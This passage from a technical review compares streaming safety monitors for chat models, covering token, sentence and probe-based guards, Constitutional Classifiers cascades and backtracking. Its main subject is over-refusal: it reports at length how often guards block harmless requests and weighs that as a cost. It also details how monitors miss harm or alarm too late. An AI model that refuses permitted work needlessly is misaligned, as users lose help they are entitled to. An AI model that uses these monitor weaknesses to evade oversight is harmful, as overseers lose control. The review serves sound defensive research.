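The average delay covers only the failures that a monitor caught, so a monitor that catches the obvious cases early and misses the slow ones will seem fast. This may have favored the single threshold on mathematics and on the red-teaming conversations, where E-valuator caught more failures. The FineHarm result is stronger, because there the single threshold caught more failures and also raised its alarms earlier.

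A single threshold can compete because the verifier rereads everything so far before giving each score, so the score already reflects earlier evidence and leaves less for a sequential test to add. That doesn't explain why Sadhuka and colleagues got the opposite result, since their verifiers reread everything too. Score quality may be part of the reason. In several of their tests, the verifier was a general chat model that stated a probability in words, and such scores are probably noisy. In the later study, E-valuator did relatively better with Llama Guard, which wasn't trained for that task, than with the specialised detector on FineHarm.

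The quality of the scores also mattered more than the choice of test. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the mathematics verifier with the chat model's own token probabilities, detection at a false alarm limit of about 30% fell from over 90% to about 50% with every monitor they used. An operator should probably start with a good verifier and one calibrated threshold, and add a sequential test only if it catches more on its own traffic.

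### When deciding at once is right

Waiting for more evidence is worthwhile only if the evidence might change the decision. With the usual costs of 1 for a false alarm and 20 for a miss, and a chance $p$ of harm, the best immediate decision has an expected loss of

$$\min(1-p,\; 20p)$$

Perfect evidence could at most remove this loss, so the formula gives the maximum benefit of waiting. At the 4.8% cut-off, that maximum is 0.95 units. It is much smaller when the prompt alone nearly settles the question: 0.01 units if the chance of harm is 99%, and 0.002 if it is 0.01%. A gate should refuse the 99% prompt immediately and answer the 0.01% prompt without further checks.

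Delay and computation widen the range of prompts for which an immediate decision is best. According to the encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis*, a sequential test may be impractical if observations arrive too late or cost too much to examine. If monitoring carries a penalty of 0.02 units per request, it can be worthwhile only when the chance of harm is between 0.1% and 98%. Computing time depends heavily on the kind of monitor. At the speeds Zhang, Estornell and colleagues measured on long answers, twenty checks would take about ten seconds of computing time with a guard model and half a second with a probe.

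An early decision is also right when the first words of an answer already do the harm. If someone asks for a stranger's home address, the whole answer is one line, so a test that needs ten passages is useless. The operator could hold the text back until the monitor has read it, but would lose the speed of streaming.

The lenient gate and monitor from the earlier table show the size of this effect. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful and users read the text as it appears. Compared with the strict gate, the lenient arrangement refuses about 33,100 fewer harmless requests, but it stops 58 harmful answers only after users have seen twelve passages. If those passages do half the damage of a full answer, the lenient arrangement is better as long as a miss is less than about 1,100 times as bad as a false alarm. If they do as much damage as a full answer, the limit falls to about 570. For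 most topics, the case for leniency is still strong. For help with a pathogen, where a miss might be 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the strict upfront gate is still better unless the operator holds the text back.

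## Building a monitor that reads the answer as it is written

A guard model trained only on complete answers does badly on unfinished ones. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to classify complete answers, and it wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless ones. When they ran it after every token of a growing answer, it wrongly flagged 36.8%, even though it stopped an answer only after flagging ten tokens. Part of the increase comes from checking so often, and part probably comes from the unfinished text, which the model wasn't trained on.

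### The label for a shared opening

Suppose two answers both begin, "Several common cleaning products become dangerous when". One goes on to explain how to store them, and the other gives instructions for hurting someone. A monitor that has read only the opening must give both the same score, so its developer has to decide what that score should be.

The simplest method copies the label of the finished answer onto every prefix. If 30 of 100 training answers that share an opening turn out harmful, the usual training loss pushes the score for that opening towards 0.3, a sensible estimate of the risk. But most openings longer than a few words occur only once in a training set, so the model gets a single label for each. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method also marks generic first words such as "I" and "The" as unsafe whenever they begin an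 unsafe answer.

Boundary labels avoid that problem by marking everything before the first harmful passage as safe and everything after it as unsafe, so the shared opening counts as safe in both answers. A forecast instead scores a prefix by how often its likely continuations turn harmful. Kavumba and colleagues give the example "To build a bomb, first you must". Boundary labels may still count this prefix as safe because it contains no instructions yet, but a forecast gives it a high score.

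A boundary monitor can act only once some harmful text exists. A forecasting monitor can act sooner, but it will sometimes stop an answer that would have stayed harmless.

### Counting flagged words

Li and colleagues labelled individual words in FineHarm, their dataset of about 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers. Roughly 12,800 of the answers are harmful. A language model labelled each sentence, and a simple rule then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful. Even in harmful answers, only about 46% of sentences and 33% of words were labelled harmful. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group, reports that manual inspection found substantial noise in these labels. It argues that harm often depends on how words combine, so a single word may have no stable label.

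The monitor that Li and colleagues trained on FineHarm, the Streaming Content Monitor, scores every token. During training it also scores the whole answer, and an extra loss term keeps the two kinds of score consistent:

$$L_{\text{logic}} = -\log\,(1 - c_{\text{whole}} + c_{\text{whole}}\, c_{\text{max}})$$

Here $c_{\text{whole}}$ is the score for the whole answer and $c_{\text{max}}$ is the highest score of any token in it. If the whole answer scores 0.9 but no token scores above 0.1, the loss is at least 1.66. If the highest token score is 0.9 instead, the loss falls to 0.09. The term therefore trains the monitor to flag at least one token in any answer it scores as harmful. Adding the term raised the share of harmful answers that the 7-billion-parameter version caught from 92.4% to 97.2%, but it also raised the share of harmless answers wrongly stopped from 0.7% to 2.3%.

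Under the delay-k rule, the monitor stops an answer once $k$ tokens have scored above a threshold. The results above use $k = 4$. Raising $k$ made the stops more accurate but lowered the detection rate from about 99% to 91%. On average, the monitor stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens, and stopped about half of them within the first 10%.

The count of flagged tokens never goes down, so the monitor is more likely to stop a harmless answer the longer it is. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags one harmless token in 500, independently of the others. With $k = 4$, it would stop about 0.9% of harmless answers with 400 tokens and 57% of those with 2,000. FineHarm's harmless answers average about 216 words, so the 2.3% false alarm rate may not hold for much longer ones. The CUSUM rule described earlier reduces this problem because harmless text brings its total back down.

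The test answers also came from the same collection as the training answers, and the monitor's F1 score for harmful answers on them was 97.2. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it averaged 74.5 on three outside benchmarks. Some of this drop reflects disagreement over what counts as harmful, since Qwen3Guard-Stream, a rival monitor of similar size, averaged 75.7 on the same benchmarks.

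### Finding the boundary or forecasting the harm

Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, labels each token as safe, controversial or unsafe, and has separate output layers for the prompt and the answer. To find where a training answer becomes unsafe, its developers generated several continuations from each prefix, measured how many were unsafe, and had a language model check the result. The monitor blocks an answer after it labels two tokens in a row as unsafe, so a single unsafe label can't end the answer.

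Labels for answers may also be more reliable than labels for prompts. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* found that existing datasets disagree more about prompts than about answers. It suggests that some dataset builders accept a borderline prompt because the model may answer it safely, while others want to block it before the model answers. A monitor that judges the answer mostly avoids this dispute.

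Kavumba and colleagues built a forecasting monitor, StreamGuard. They also generated continuations, but they kept the average as the training target where Qwen's developers had turned it into a boundary:

$$\hat v_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} O(x,\, y_{\le t},\, \tilde y^{(m)})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{\le t}$ is the answer so far, $\tilde y^{(m)}$ is one of $M$ continuations, and $O$ is a judge's harm score from 0 to 1. Four open models each wrote four continuations, so $M$ was 16. The prompts and answers came from the training splits of four publicly available safety datasets.

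The table compares the two monitors at 8 billion parameters. An alarm is on time if it comes before the end of the first harmful sentence. The last two rows use the highest or lowest harm score among the continuations instead of the average.

| Monitor | On time | Late | Missed | Harmless XSTest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict mode | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
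| StreamGuard, average | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, highest score | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| StreamGuard, lowest score | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

StreamGuard missed fewer harmful answers at about the same false alarm rate. However, the timing figures are weak evidence of whether either monitor can wait for harm to appear. All 813 answers in the timing test are harmful, and in 91% of them the harm begins in the first sentence. An alarm on the first word would also count as on time. Kavumba and colleagues don't report how much of each answer the monitors read before stopping, and their false alarm rates don't include refusals by the chat model.

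A forecast also depends on which model writes the continuations. The monitor caught 85.9% of harmful answers on time when Qwen2.5-7B wrote all the continuations and 93.8% when Llama 3 8B did, but false alarms rose to 5.2% with Llama. An operator whose chat model rarely turns harmful would ideally want forecasts based on that model's own behavior.

The *SingProbe Technical Report* shows how many harmless answers a forecast can stop. Ant Group's researchers scored 500 safe prefixes with a probe and had a chat model continue each one eight times. About 2% of the continuations turned unsafe in the lowest-scoring group, compared with 43% in the highest, so more than half of the answers stopped in the highest-scoring group would have been harmless. Stopping that group would still be right under the earlier cut-off of 4.8%, but it would cause the same kind of over-refusal as an upfront gate, because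 the monitor acts before the content exists.

When the forecast is bad, the system can try a different continuation instead of refusing. A small simulation used 16 prompts with safe openings that could lead to either safe or unsafe answers, and generated 24 short continuations of each. Discarding the half with the highest risk scores reduced the share of unsafe final answers from about 76% to 53% without any refusals, though 53% is still far too high to rely on.

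### Reasoning about what comes next

A monitor can also check a suspicious token more carefully before stopping the answer. In *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), when a fast token check raises an alarm, a second model summarises what will probably come next and uses that summary to reason about whether the text is safe. The system stops the answer only if both verdicts are "unsafe". For example, if the token check flags the word "overdose" in an answer about preventing overdoses, the second model can overrule it.

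To train the second model, Wang and colleagues cut answers off at random points and had GPT-4o write a summary of the missing part and the safety reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the summaries with the real endings so that the researchers could discard poor matches.

They then measured how often the whole system refused, which most papers on monitors leave out. With each guard in place, GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 answered the prompts, and GPT-5 judged the results. The table gives averages over four sets of harmless prompts and four sets of disguised harmful ones. The first three guards are versions of Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters.

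| Guard | GPT-4o: harmless requests refused | GPT-4o: harmful requests that succeeded | DeepSeek-R1: harmless requests refused | DeepSeek-R1: harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 26.2% | 55.7% | 22.1% | 60.7% |
| Prompt and whole answer | 17.1% | 30.3% | 15.7% | 16.3% |
| Token by token | 28.4% | 17.2% | 19.4% | 8.6% |
| Token by token, 8 billion parameters | 11.4% | 24.0% | 11.3% | 15.9% |
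| FreoStream, 0.6 billion parameters | 7.2% | 12.5% | 9.4% | 6.4% |

The first two rows are some of the most direct evidence that deciding from the prompt alone causes avoidable errors, because letting the guard also read the answer reduced both kinds of error for both chat models. However, the small token-by-token monitor refused slightly more harmless requests to GPT-4o than the prompt-only guard did. Reading the answer therefore helps less if the monitor acts on fragments that it can't interpret.

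Almost all of FreoStream's improvement on harmless requests came from the second verdict. With GPT-4o, removing it raised needless refusals from 7.2% to 28.7%, while the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell only from 12.5% to 12.0%. The second verdict therefore reversed many false alarms and very few correct ones.

Wang and colleagues didn't include an unguarded chat model, so it isn't clear how many of the remaining refusals were GPT-4o's own. The larger token monitor's figures are also uncertain, because its needless refusal rate is 16.7% in another comparison in the same paper. The chat model also keeps writing while the second model reasons, which can take up to 1,024 tokens. The paper doesn't report how much of a harmful answer the system produces before it stops, so an operator might still have to hold the text back.

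### Checking by token, sentence or whole answer

A monitor that checks the whole answer has the most context, but the operator must either make the user wait for the check or show them unchecked text. Checking every token removes the wait but is somewhat less accurate. Kavumba and colleagues list an average F1 of 83.6 for the version of Qwen3Guard that reads whole answers and 80.4 for the streaming version, both at 8 billion parameters.

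*SentGuard* describes a compromise in which the monitor checks the answer at the end of each sentence. The chat model writes into a hidden buffer. While it writes one sentence, the monitor checks the text up to the end of the previous one, and the user sees only sentences that have passed. The user never sees a sentence containing an obvious harmful recipe, but if the harm builds up gradually, they may already have seen earlier sentences.

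Running the checks while the chat model writes adds only 36 milliseconds of delay, the time the final check takes, as long as the model writes no faster than about 160 tokens a second. Pausing the model for every check would add 576 milliseconds to a typical test answer, which had 16 short chunks. These figures come from a simulation that replayed stored answers.

SentGuard presents a dataset of 62,000 complete and partial conversations, with most of the partial unsafe answers taken from around the first harmful sentence. It compares its 4-billion-parameter monitor with others on five test sets, one made from its own data. Every monitor ran at each sentence, and flagging a safe answer at any point counted as a false alarm. The table gives averages over the five sets.

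| Monitor | Trained on | Harmful answers caught within two sentences | Safe answers flagged at any point |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Whole answers | 80.1% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | Whole answers | 77.9% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion parameters | Tokens | 69.6% | 9.3% |
| SentGuard | Sentences | 90.5% | 7.4% |

The two guards trained on whole answers again raised many false alarms on unfinished text. On the team's own test set, which includes written-out reasoning and answers, each flagged about 45% of safe cases. SentGuard's false-alarm rate also varied between test sets. It flagged 15.2% of safe answers in one set. On XSTest it flagged 4.6%, slightly more than Qwen3Guard-Stream's 3.8%.

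Training on partial answers raised SentGuard's detection within two sentences from 61.3% to 88.7% on one benchmark. The paper gives no false alarm rate for the version trained without them, so some of that gain could come from the monitor flagging text more readily.

SentGuard read between 4.7% and 26.7% of a harmful answer before stopping it, depending on the test set. The answers differed greatly in length, and combining these shares with the number of tokens saved suggests that the monitor read roughly 16 to 23 tokens in every set. An operator should therefore measure the delay by how many words a user could see before the alarm, since the same number of words is a larger share of a shorter answer.

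Twenty tokens is about one sentence. A monitor that decides this early may have detected little more than that the chat model has begun to comply with a harmful request. That is useful, because a prompt filter doesn't have this information. But good results on such answers don't show that the monitor can follow a long answer and stop it when it turns harmful.

### Reading the model's internal activity

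A probe can monitor the answer by reusing computation the chat model has already done, as in *Any-Depth Alignment*. Ant Group's SingProbe reads three layers of the model at every token and estimates how unsafe the answer is so far. It added less than 0.5% to the time between tokens. Ant Group has released versions for 29 open models. Each version works only with the model it was trained on, and the operator needs access to that model's internal activity. StreamGuard and SentGuard read ordinary text, so they can also monitor a model the operator can use only through another company's service.

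SingProbe learns token scores from labels on whole answers, using a loss related to one that Anthropic developed for its classifiers. Each token's weight in the loss depends on the probe's current estimate $p_t$ that the answer is unsafe:

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\beta p_t/T}}{\sum_i e^{\beta p_i/T}}$$

$T$ controls how strongly the weights favour high estimates. With $\beta = 1$ and $T = 0.2$, a token with an estimate of 0.9 counts about 55 times as much as one with 0.1. The "harmful" label on a harmful answer therefore mostly affects the dangerous passage and has little effect on an innocent opening. When the same opening appears in a harmless answer, no dangerous passage dominates the weights, so the probe learns to score the opening as safe. Early in training, when the estimates are still unreliable, $\beta$ stays close to 0 and all tokens count about equally.

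The researchers built SingStreamBench to test this. It has 210 manually verified cases, and a larger version has 2,428. Some cases pair a harmful request with a safe refusal. Others start safe and stay safe, or put background information or a disclaimer before the harmful part. A monitor that reacts only to the request or to alarming words should do badly on this benchmark.

The researchers measured how well each monitor ranked tokens, using an AUROC in which every token before the harmful part counts as safe. On FineHarm, SingProbe and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream both scored 0.955. On the benchmark of 210 verified cases, which was designed to include the safe openings that most older datasets lack, SingProbe scored 0.960 and Qwen3Guard-Stream 0.868. A probe that used the same chat model but weighted all tokens equally scored 0.918, so the weighting accounts for part of SingProbe's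 lead. The comparison may favour SingProbe somewhat, because the same language model helped label its training data and mark where harm begins in the benchmark.

An AUROC doesn't give a false alarm rate at any particular threshold, but the report does include one for ordinary questions about mathematics, coding and general knowledge. SingProbe flagged between 0.01% and 0.04% of the model's answers to them. This suggests that the probe will rarely disturb everyday use, but those questions are far from the safety boundary, so the figure doesn't show how often it would flag answers to a nurse asking about lethal doses. The report also omits how often the chat model refused and how many tokens SingProbe read before its alarms.

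### Alarms that come too early or too late

Fang and colleagues had people mark the first unsafe token in 300 answers and compared it with the point at which monitors intervened. The Streaming Content Monitor and Qwen3Guard-Stream tended to stop an answer well before any unsafe content appeared. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the monitors reacting to keywords. But when an answer does become harmful, stopping it early because of a keyword looks the same as correctly predicting the harm, so telling the two apart requires testing the monitors on harmless answers with similar openings.

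Common measures of speed count alarms raised before the harm began as successes. These include SentGuard's share of harmful answers caught within two sentences and the share that Kavumba and colleagues count as on time. A developer who tunes a monitor to improve these figures alone could end up with one that works much like a prompt filter, deciding after only the first few words of the answer.

Fang and colleagues' own monitor, NExT-Guard, stopped answers closer to the points that people had marked. It needs no token labels. It breaks a guard model's internal activity into many separate features, picks the 32 or so that best distinguish unsafe examples from safe ones, and stops the answer when their weighted sum is too high. Its average F1 on three sets of answers was 84.3, compared with 77.0 for the best rival streaming monitor. But its lead comes from one set, and its average on the other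 two was slightly lower than that rival's. The paper's main comparison gives only F1 scores, so it doesn't show how many harmless answers NExT-Guard would stop.

Monitors can also miss harm that is already in the answer. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that many guard models treat refusal wording as a sign that an answer is safe, even when the rest of it is harmful.

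Late alarms are harder to judge from the published figures. StreamGuard was late on 2.5% of harmful answers, but that number doesn't show whether the user saw one extra sentence or a complete set of instructions. If the operator holds back one sentence at a time, an alarm that comes one sentence late still lets a harmful sentence through. Holding back more text would catch it, but the user would wait longer for every answer to start, including the harmless ones.

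## Combining early and late checks in a deployed system

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example of early and late checks running together on real traffic. They are meant to stop the chat model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and they work alongside the model's own refusals. The "constitution" is a written list of the kinds of content to block and to allow. Language models write training examples for each item on the list, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on those examples.

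### From 44% to under 1%

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation, in which one classifier screens the prompt and a streaming monitor scores the answer at every token without reading the prompt. The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The team had prioritized resistance to attacks, so Anthropic never intended that rate for its users. Later versions refused far less.

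| | Prototype | Improved version | Improved version, chemical weapons only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content to block | Weapons of mass destruction | Weapons of mass destruction | Chemical weapons |
| Model used to build the classifiers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku (smaller) | Claude 3.5 Haiku, before its chat training |
| Refusals on Claude.ai | About 44% | About 1.74% | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |

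Anthropic greatly expanded the rules describing harmless content, reset the thresholds, added more training data in more varied forms, and switched to a smaller model. For the chemical weapons version, it also narrowed the constitution and left out some machine-generated training examples, because the supposedly harmless ones were too similar to harmful ones. No published experiment shows how much each of these simultaneous changes reduced refusals.

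All three versions had a prompt classifier and a streaming monitor, so the timing of the checks can't explain the drop. Narrowing the constitution can't explain most of it either, because refusals had already fallen by a factor of 25 before that change. As the prototype shows, a system with weak classifiers or strict thresholds can refuse nearly half its traffic even if it checks the answer as it is written.

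Training the classifiers on the examples of harmless content also improved their detection of harmful content by over 40%, with false alarms held at a fixed limit. Training on ordinary chemistry lowers the scores a classifier gives it, so the operator can lower the threshold and catch more attacks without refusing more students.

Anthropic chose the prompt threshold and the answer threshold together. It tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most attacks while the whole system stayed within set limits on harmless conversations. Tuning the thresholds together is a practical way to benefit from a later check, which reduces over-refusal only if the first check becomes more lenient.

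The 0.38-point increase amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, so the true figure could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.55 points. The increase is also an average over all topics. On 1,000 harmless user conversations about chemistry, the classifiers blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% the chat model itself refused. They raised false alarms on 26% of a set of very hard chemistry exam questions, compared with 1.5% of an easier set. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms at the same level of detection, which suggests that a weak classifier was part of the cause.

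### Predicting the whole answer from its beginning

The streaming monitor in the first generation estimates, after each token, whether the complete answer will be harmful. If $p_t$ is its estimate after token $t$, and the label $y$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, the simplest training loss is

$$L = -\sum_t \big[\,y \log p_t + (1-y)\log(1-p_t)\,\big]$$

This treats every token's estimate separately, but the deployed monitor doesn't. It stops the answer the first time an estimate exceeds the threshold, and nothing can reverse the stop. What matters is therefore the highest estimate so far, or cumulative maximum:

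$$m_t = \max_{i \le t} p_i$$

Suppose a harmless answer gets estimates of 0.1, 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. In use, a threshold of 0.5 would end this answer at the third token, regardless of the two low estimates that follow. The simple loss is 2.0 because it counts the spike once. If the cumulative maximum replaces $p_t$ in the formula, the spike counts at each of the last three tokens, and the loss rises to 5.0. Training then penalizes a brief false alarm much more heavily.

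Training can become unstable because only the highest-scoring token affects it at each position. Sharma and colleagues therefore start with the ordinary estimates and gradually shift to the cumulative maximum over the first three-quarters of training.

Streaming made the monitor somewhat less accurate. Classifiers performed better when they output a word, as Anthropic's prompt classifier does, than when they output a number at each token. Anthropic still used the numerical version for answers because it was simpler to run while the text streamed.

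The monitor can also stop an answer too late. In tests with about 10,000 attack attempts, a judge model rated the text released before the stop as already harmful in about 1.2% of cases. A software error once let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the monitor had raised an alarm. An operator therefore has to test the mechanism that stops the text as well as the classifier.

### Reading the prompt and the answer together

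A monitor that reads only the answer lacks context. "Mix the powder with water and leave it overnight" could come from a bread recipe or from instructions for something dangerous, and the prompt often shows which. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads both the prompt and the answer. It checks the prompt first, then rechecks the conversation after each new batch of answer tokens.

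The paper compares four systems. The costs in the table are relative to the first.

| System | Model it guarded | Computing cost | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

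Human testers found serious weaknesses in each of the three later systems at less than half the rate they did in the first. The lower refusal rates therefore don't seem to have come from letting more attacks through.

The first two rows are the closest public comparison between a separate prompt gate and continuous checking in context. Switching to an exchange classifier roughly halved refusals, from 73 to 38 per 100,000 requests. The exchange classifier was a prompt classifier that Cunningham and colleagues ran on the growing conversation without special training, so a new training method can't explain the improvement.

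Other differences between the two systems might explain the gap in their refusal rates. The old system's answer classifier was smaller than the exchange classifier, so some of its extra refusals may be due to a weaker model rather than the missing context. The two systems also guarded different chat models, whose users may have sent different requests. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the choice of guarded model hardly affects resistance to attacks, but it may still affect refusals. The traffic also comes from different periods, because each rate covers its system's first week in production.

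The thresholds also complicate the comparison. Anthropic set them so that each system refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and the gap in refusal rates appeared only on production traffic. Reading the exchange may have made the threshold carry over better to new traffic, or the production traffic may have been easier.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of deciding early, because the old system already checked answers as they streamed and the new one still checks the prompt before the model replies. A cleaner experiment would run one classifier on the prompt alone, then run it repeatedly on the exchange for the same traffic, with thresholds set so that both runs catch the same share of harmful requests.

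The new arrangement prevented at most 35 refusals per 100,000 requests. Earlier improvements to training data, thresholds and models had already cut the refusal rate from 44% to below 2%.

### Escalating a suspicious case

The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the old pair. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. Only the second stage can block an exchange. In the terms of Chow's rule, the first stage either clears a case or abstains.

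The first stage can therefore raise many false alarms without annoying users. In the two-stage cascade, the first stage flagged about 10% of traffic, and the system refused 0.036%. Compute use fell by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier, although a newer second-stage model and more efficient software account for much of that reduction.

In the final system, the first stage is a probe that reads the chat model's internal activity, which takes almost no extra compute. It escalated about 5.5% of traffic during a month-long trial from December 2025. Out of every 100,000 requests, about 5,500 went to the second stage and about 50 were refused. If every alarm from the probe had led to a refusal, the system would have refused about 110 times as many requests. Anthropic could instead have raised the probe's threshold until it flagged only 50 requests, but the probe would then have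 missed more attacks.

A two-stage cascade can't block a harmful exchange that its first stage doesn't flag. If the first stage flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the second blocks 95% of those, the system blocks about 93%. Anthropic therefore set the first-stage threshold in its cascade low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

The second stage in the final system doesn't discard the probe's score. It combines the raw scores of the probe and a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5:

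$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The combination works better than either score alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Their scores on attack attempts were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, so the second score added more information. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did, which makes the second check especially valuable to scientists.

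OpenAI uses a similar design. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's first stage checks whether a conversation is about a dangerous topic such as biology, while Anthropic's first stage checks for attempts to get around the safeguards.

The newest of the four systems refused slightly more often than the two-stage cascade but used about an eighth of the compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports an 87% drop in refusals from the original system. It compares the newest system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38-percentage-point increase from 2025, which was measured differently and with a different constitution. The drop is about 32% when compared with the 0.073% rate for separate classifiers in the 2026 paper.

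Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. Some of the refused queries may have been harmful, so the false alarm rate could be lower than 0.05%.

### Training the probe to avoid brief false alarms

A probe that scores every token has many chances to stop a harmless answer. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this risk in two ways.

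The first is smoothing. During training, they replaced each raw score $z_t$ with the average of the last 16:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

Suppose fifteen tokens have a raw score of −4 and one has a score of 8. The high score alone corresponds to a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average of −3.25 corresponds to about 4%, so the answer continues. Averaging also delays real alarms. If the scores jump from −4 to 4 when harm begins, the 16-token average takes eight tokens to reach zero. In use, the probe instead keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

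The other is a softmax-weighted loss, which, like SingProbe's related method, gives more weight to the positions that look most harmful. Here the weights depend on the smoothed scores. The loss therefore heavily penalizes any confident false alarm in a harmless answer, which suits a monitor whose alarm blocks everything that follows.

Using both changes worked better than using either alone. On stored attack attempts, with every probe set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the combination also let fewer attacks succeed than the cumulative maximum did, including the version Anthropic phased in gradually in 2025.

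### What can follow an alarm

When a check raises an alarm, the system can do several things besides refuse. The choice determines how badly a false alarm affects a harmless user.

| Response | What a harmless user gets after a false alarm | Cost when there is no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the answer | The text so far, without the rest | None beyond the monitoring |
| Withdraw the text | Nothing, or a refusal | A delay, if the system holds text back |
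| Backtrack and rewrite | A slower answer, or a refusal | A short delay, if the system holds text back |
| Escalate to a better check | Usually the full answer | Very little |
| Resample until a guard approves | A slower answer, perhaps with something missing | Checks on every passage |

Stopping partway through an answer is the simplest response, but a partial answer can be worse than none, because a user might run an unfinished program or follow instructions that lack their final warning. Withdrawing the text avoids that problem, but it prevents harm only if the user hasn't yet read or saved it. To withdraw text reliably, the system must therefore hold it back until it has been checked, which delays the answer for every user.

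In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to undo a bad start by producing a special reset token. The system then discards everything written so far, and the model begins again. The model can still see the discarded text, which helps it write a safer second attempt. Training included examples where resetting was right and others where it was wrong.

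On about 1,000 harmful prompts, the share of unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B fell from 5.2% to 1.5%, and its score on a general test of helpfulness didn't fall. The model reset on about half of these prompts, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that some resets discarded safe text. On average, users would have waited an extra second for the first useful words, and the system produced about 12% less useful text per second. Making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of this slowdown and kept safety similar. On ordinary tasks, the models almost never reset.

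A needless reset is less harmful than a needless refusal if the second attempt answers the question. But the model learned to follow a reset with a safe reply, which for a harmful prompt is often a refusal. A developer would need to test the model on harmless prompts that look dangerous to find out how often a needless reset ends in a refusal.

Discarding a whole response is wasteful when only one passage is at fault. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of several pages of correct code that contain a single offensive comment. The paper's model can instead produce a command to delete the last $x$ tokens and then continue from there. The system keeps a small buffer of unreleased text so that it can delete the faulty passage before the user sees it. If the fault goes back further than the buffer, the user has already seen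 part of it.

The model learns when to backtrack from a reward of 1 for a safe answer, −1 for an unsafe one and −0.5 for deleting something harmless. A successful repair also earns 1, and a failed one −0.2. Let $q$ be the chance that a passage breaks the rules. If repairs always succeed, deleting the passage has an expected reward of $1.5q - 0.5$ and keeping it has an expected reward of $1 - 2q$. Deleting is therefore better only when $q$ exceeds about 43%, far above the 4.8% cut-off for an operator who considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Such an operator would need to change the rewards.

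Training a model to backtrack can also make its ordinary answers worse. Sel and colleagues found that a model trained on data from an earlier backtracking method won 28% of comparisons with a standard model, as judged by a stronger model. Their own method, which creates training data by inserting faults into good answers, raised the figure to 49%.

Escalating a flagged request to a better check is the gentlest response for harmless users, because most of them never learn that the first stage flagged it. Designers still have to choose whether the system keeps streaming text while the second check runs. If it does, some harmful text may get out, and if it pauses, the 5.5% of users whose requests reach the second stage have to wait. Anthropic estimates that the whole system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

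**Certified generation.** *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, October 2026) combines backtracking with a statistical guarantee. The system divides the answer into claims, roughly one sentence each, and a guard model checks the text at the end of each claim. If the estimated risk is too high, the system discards that claim and generates a new one. If it gets stuck, it slightly alters the chat model's stored internal activity to produce more varied attempts.

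To get the guarantee, the operator runs the system on a set of calibration prompts and records the average risk. The method then calculates an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the average risk for new prompts of the same kind. For example, if the guard finds no risk in the answers to 500 calibration prompts, the average risk for new prompts is at most about 0.6% with 95% confidence.

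The guarantee covers risk as the guard model scores it, so it doesn't cover kinds of harm the guard fails to detect. It also no longer applies if users' prompts differ from those in the calibration set. Kang and colleagues ran their main tests on harmful requests, so the results don't show how the method affects harmless ones.

The system may over-refuse in a way that is hard to notice. Kang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and without the disturbances, it produces the chat model's usual answers except those the guard rejects. Suppose the guard wrongly rejects every sentence that states a medicine's maximum safe dose. A nurse would then get a fluent answer without the dose, with no sign that it was missing. If the system had refused outright, the nurse would at least have known to look elsewhere.

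The method took about seven seconds per answer, or under five when the guard reused its earlier computation. Generating ten complete answers and choosing the safest took more than 40 seconds. A five-second delay may be acceptable for a written report, but many chat users would notice it.

### Holding back models in late 2026

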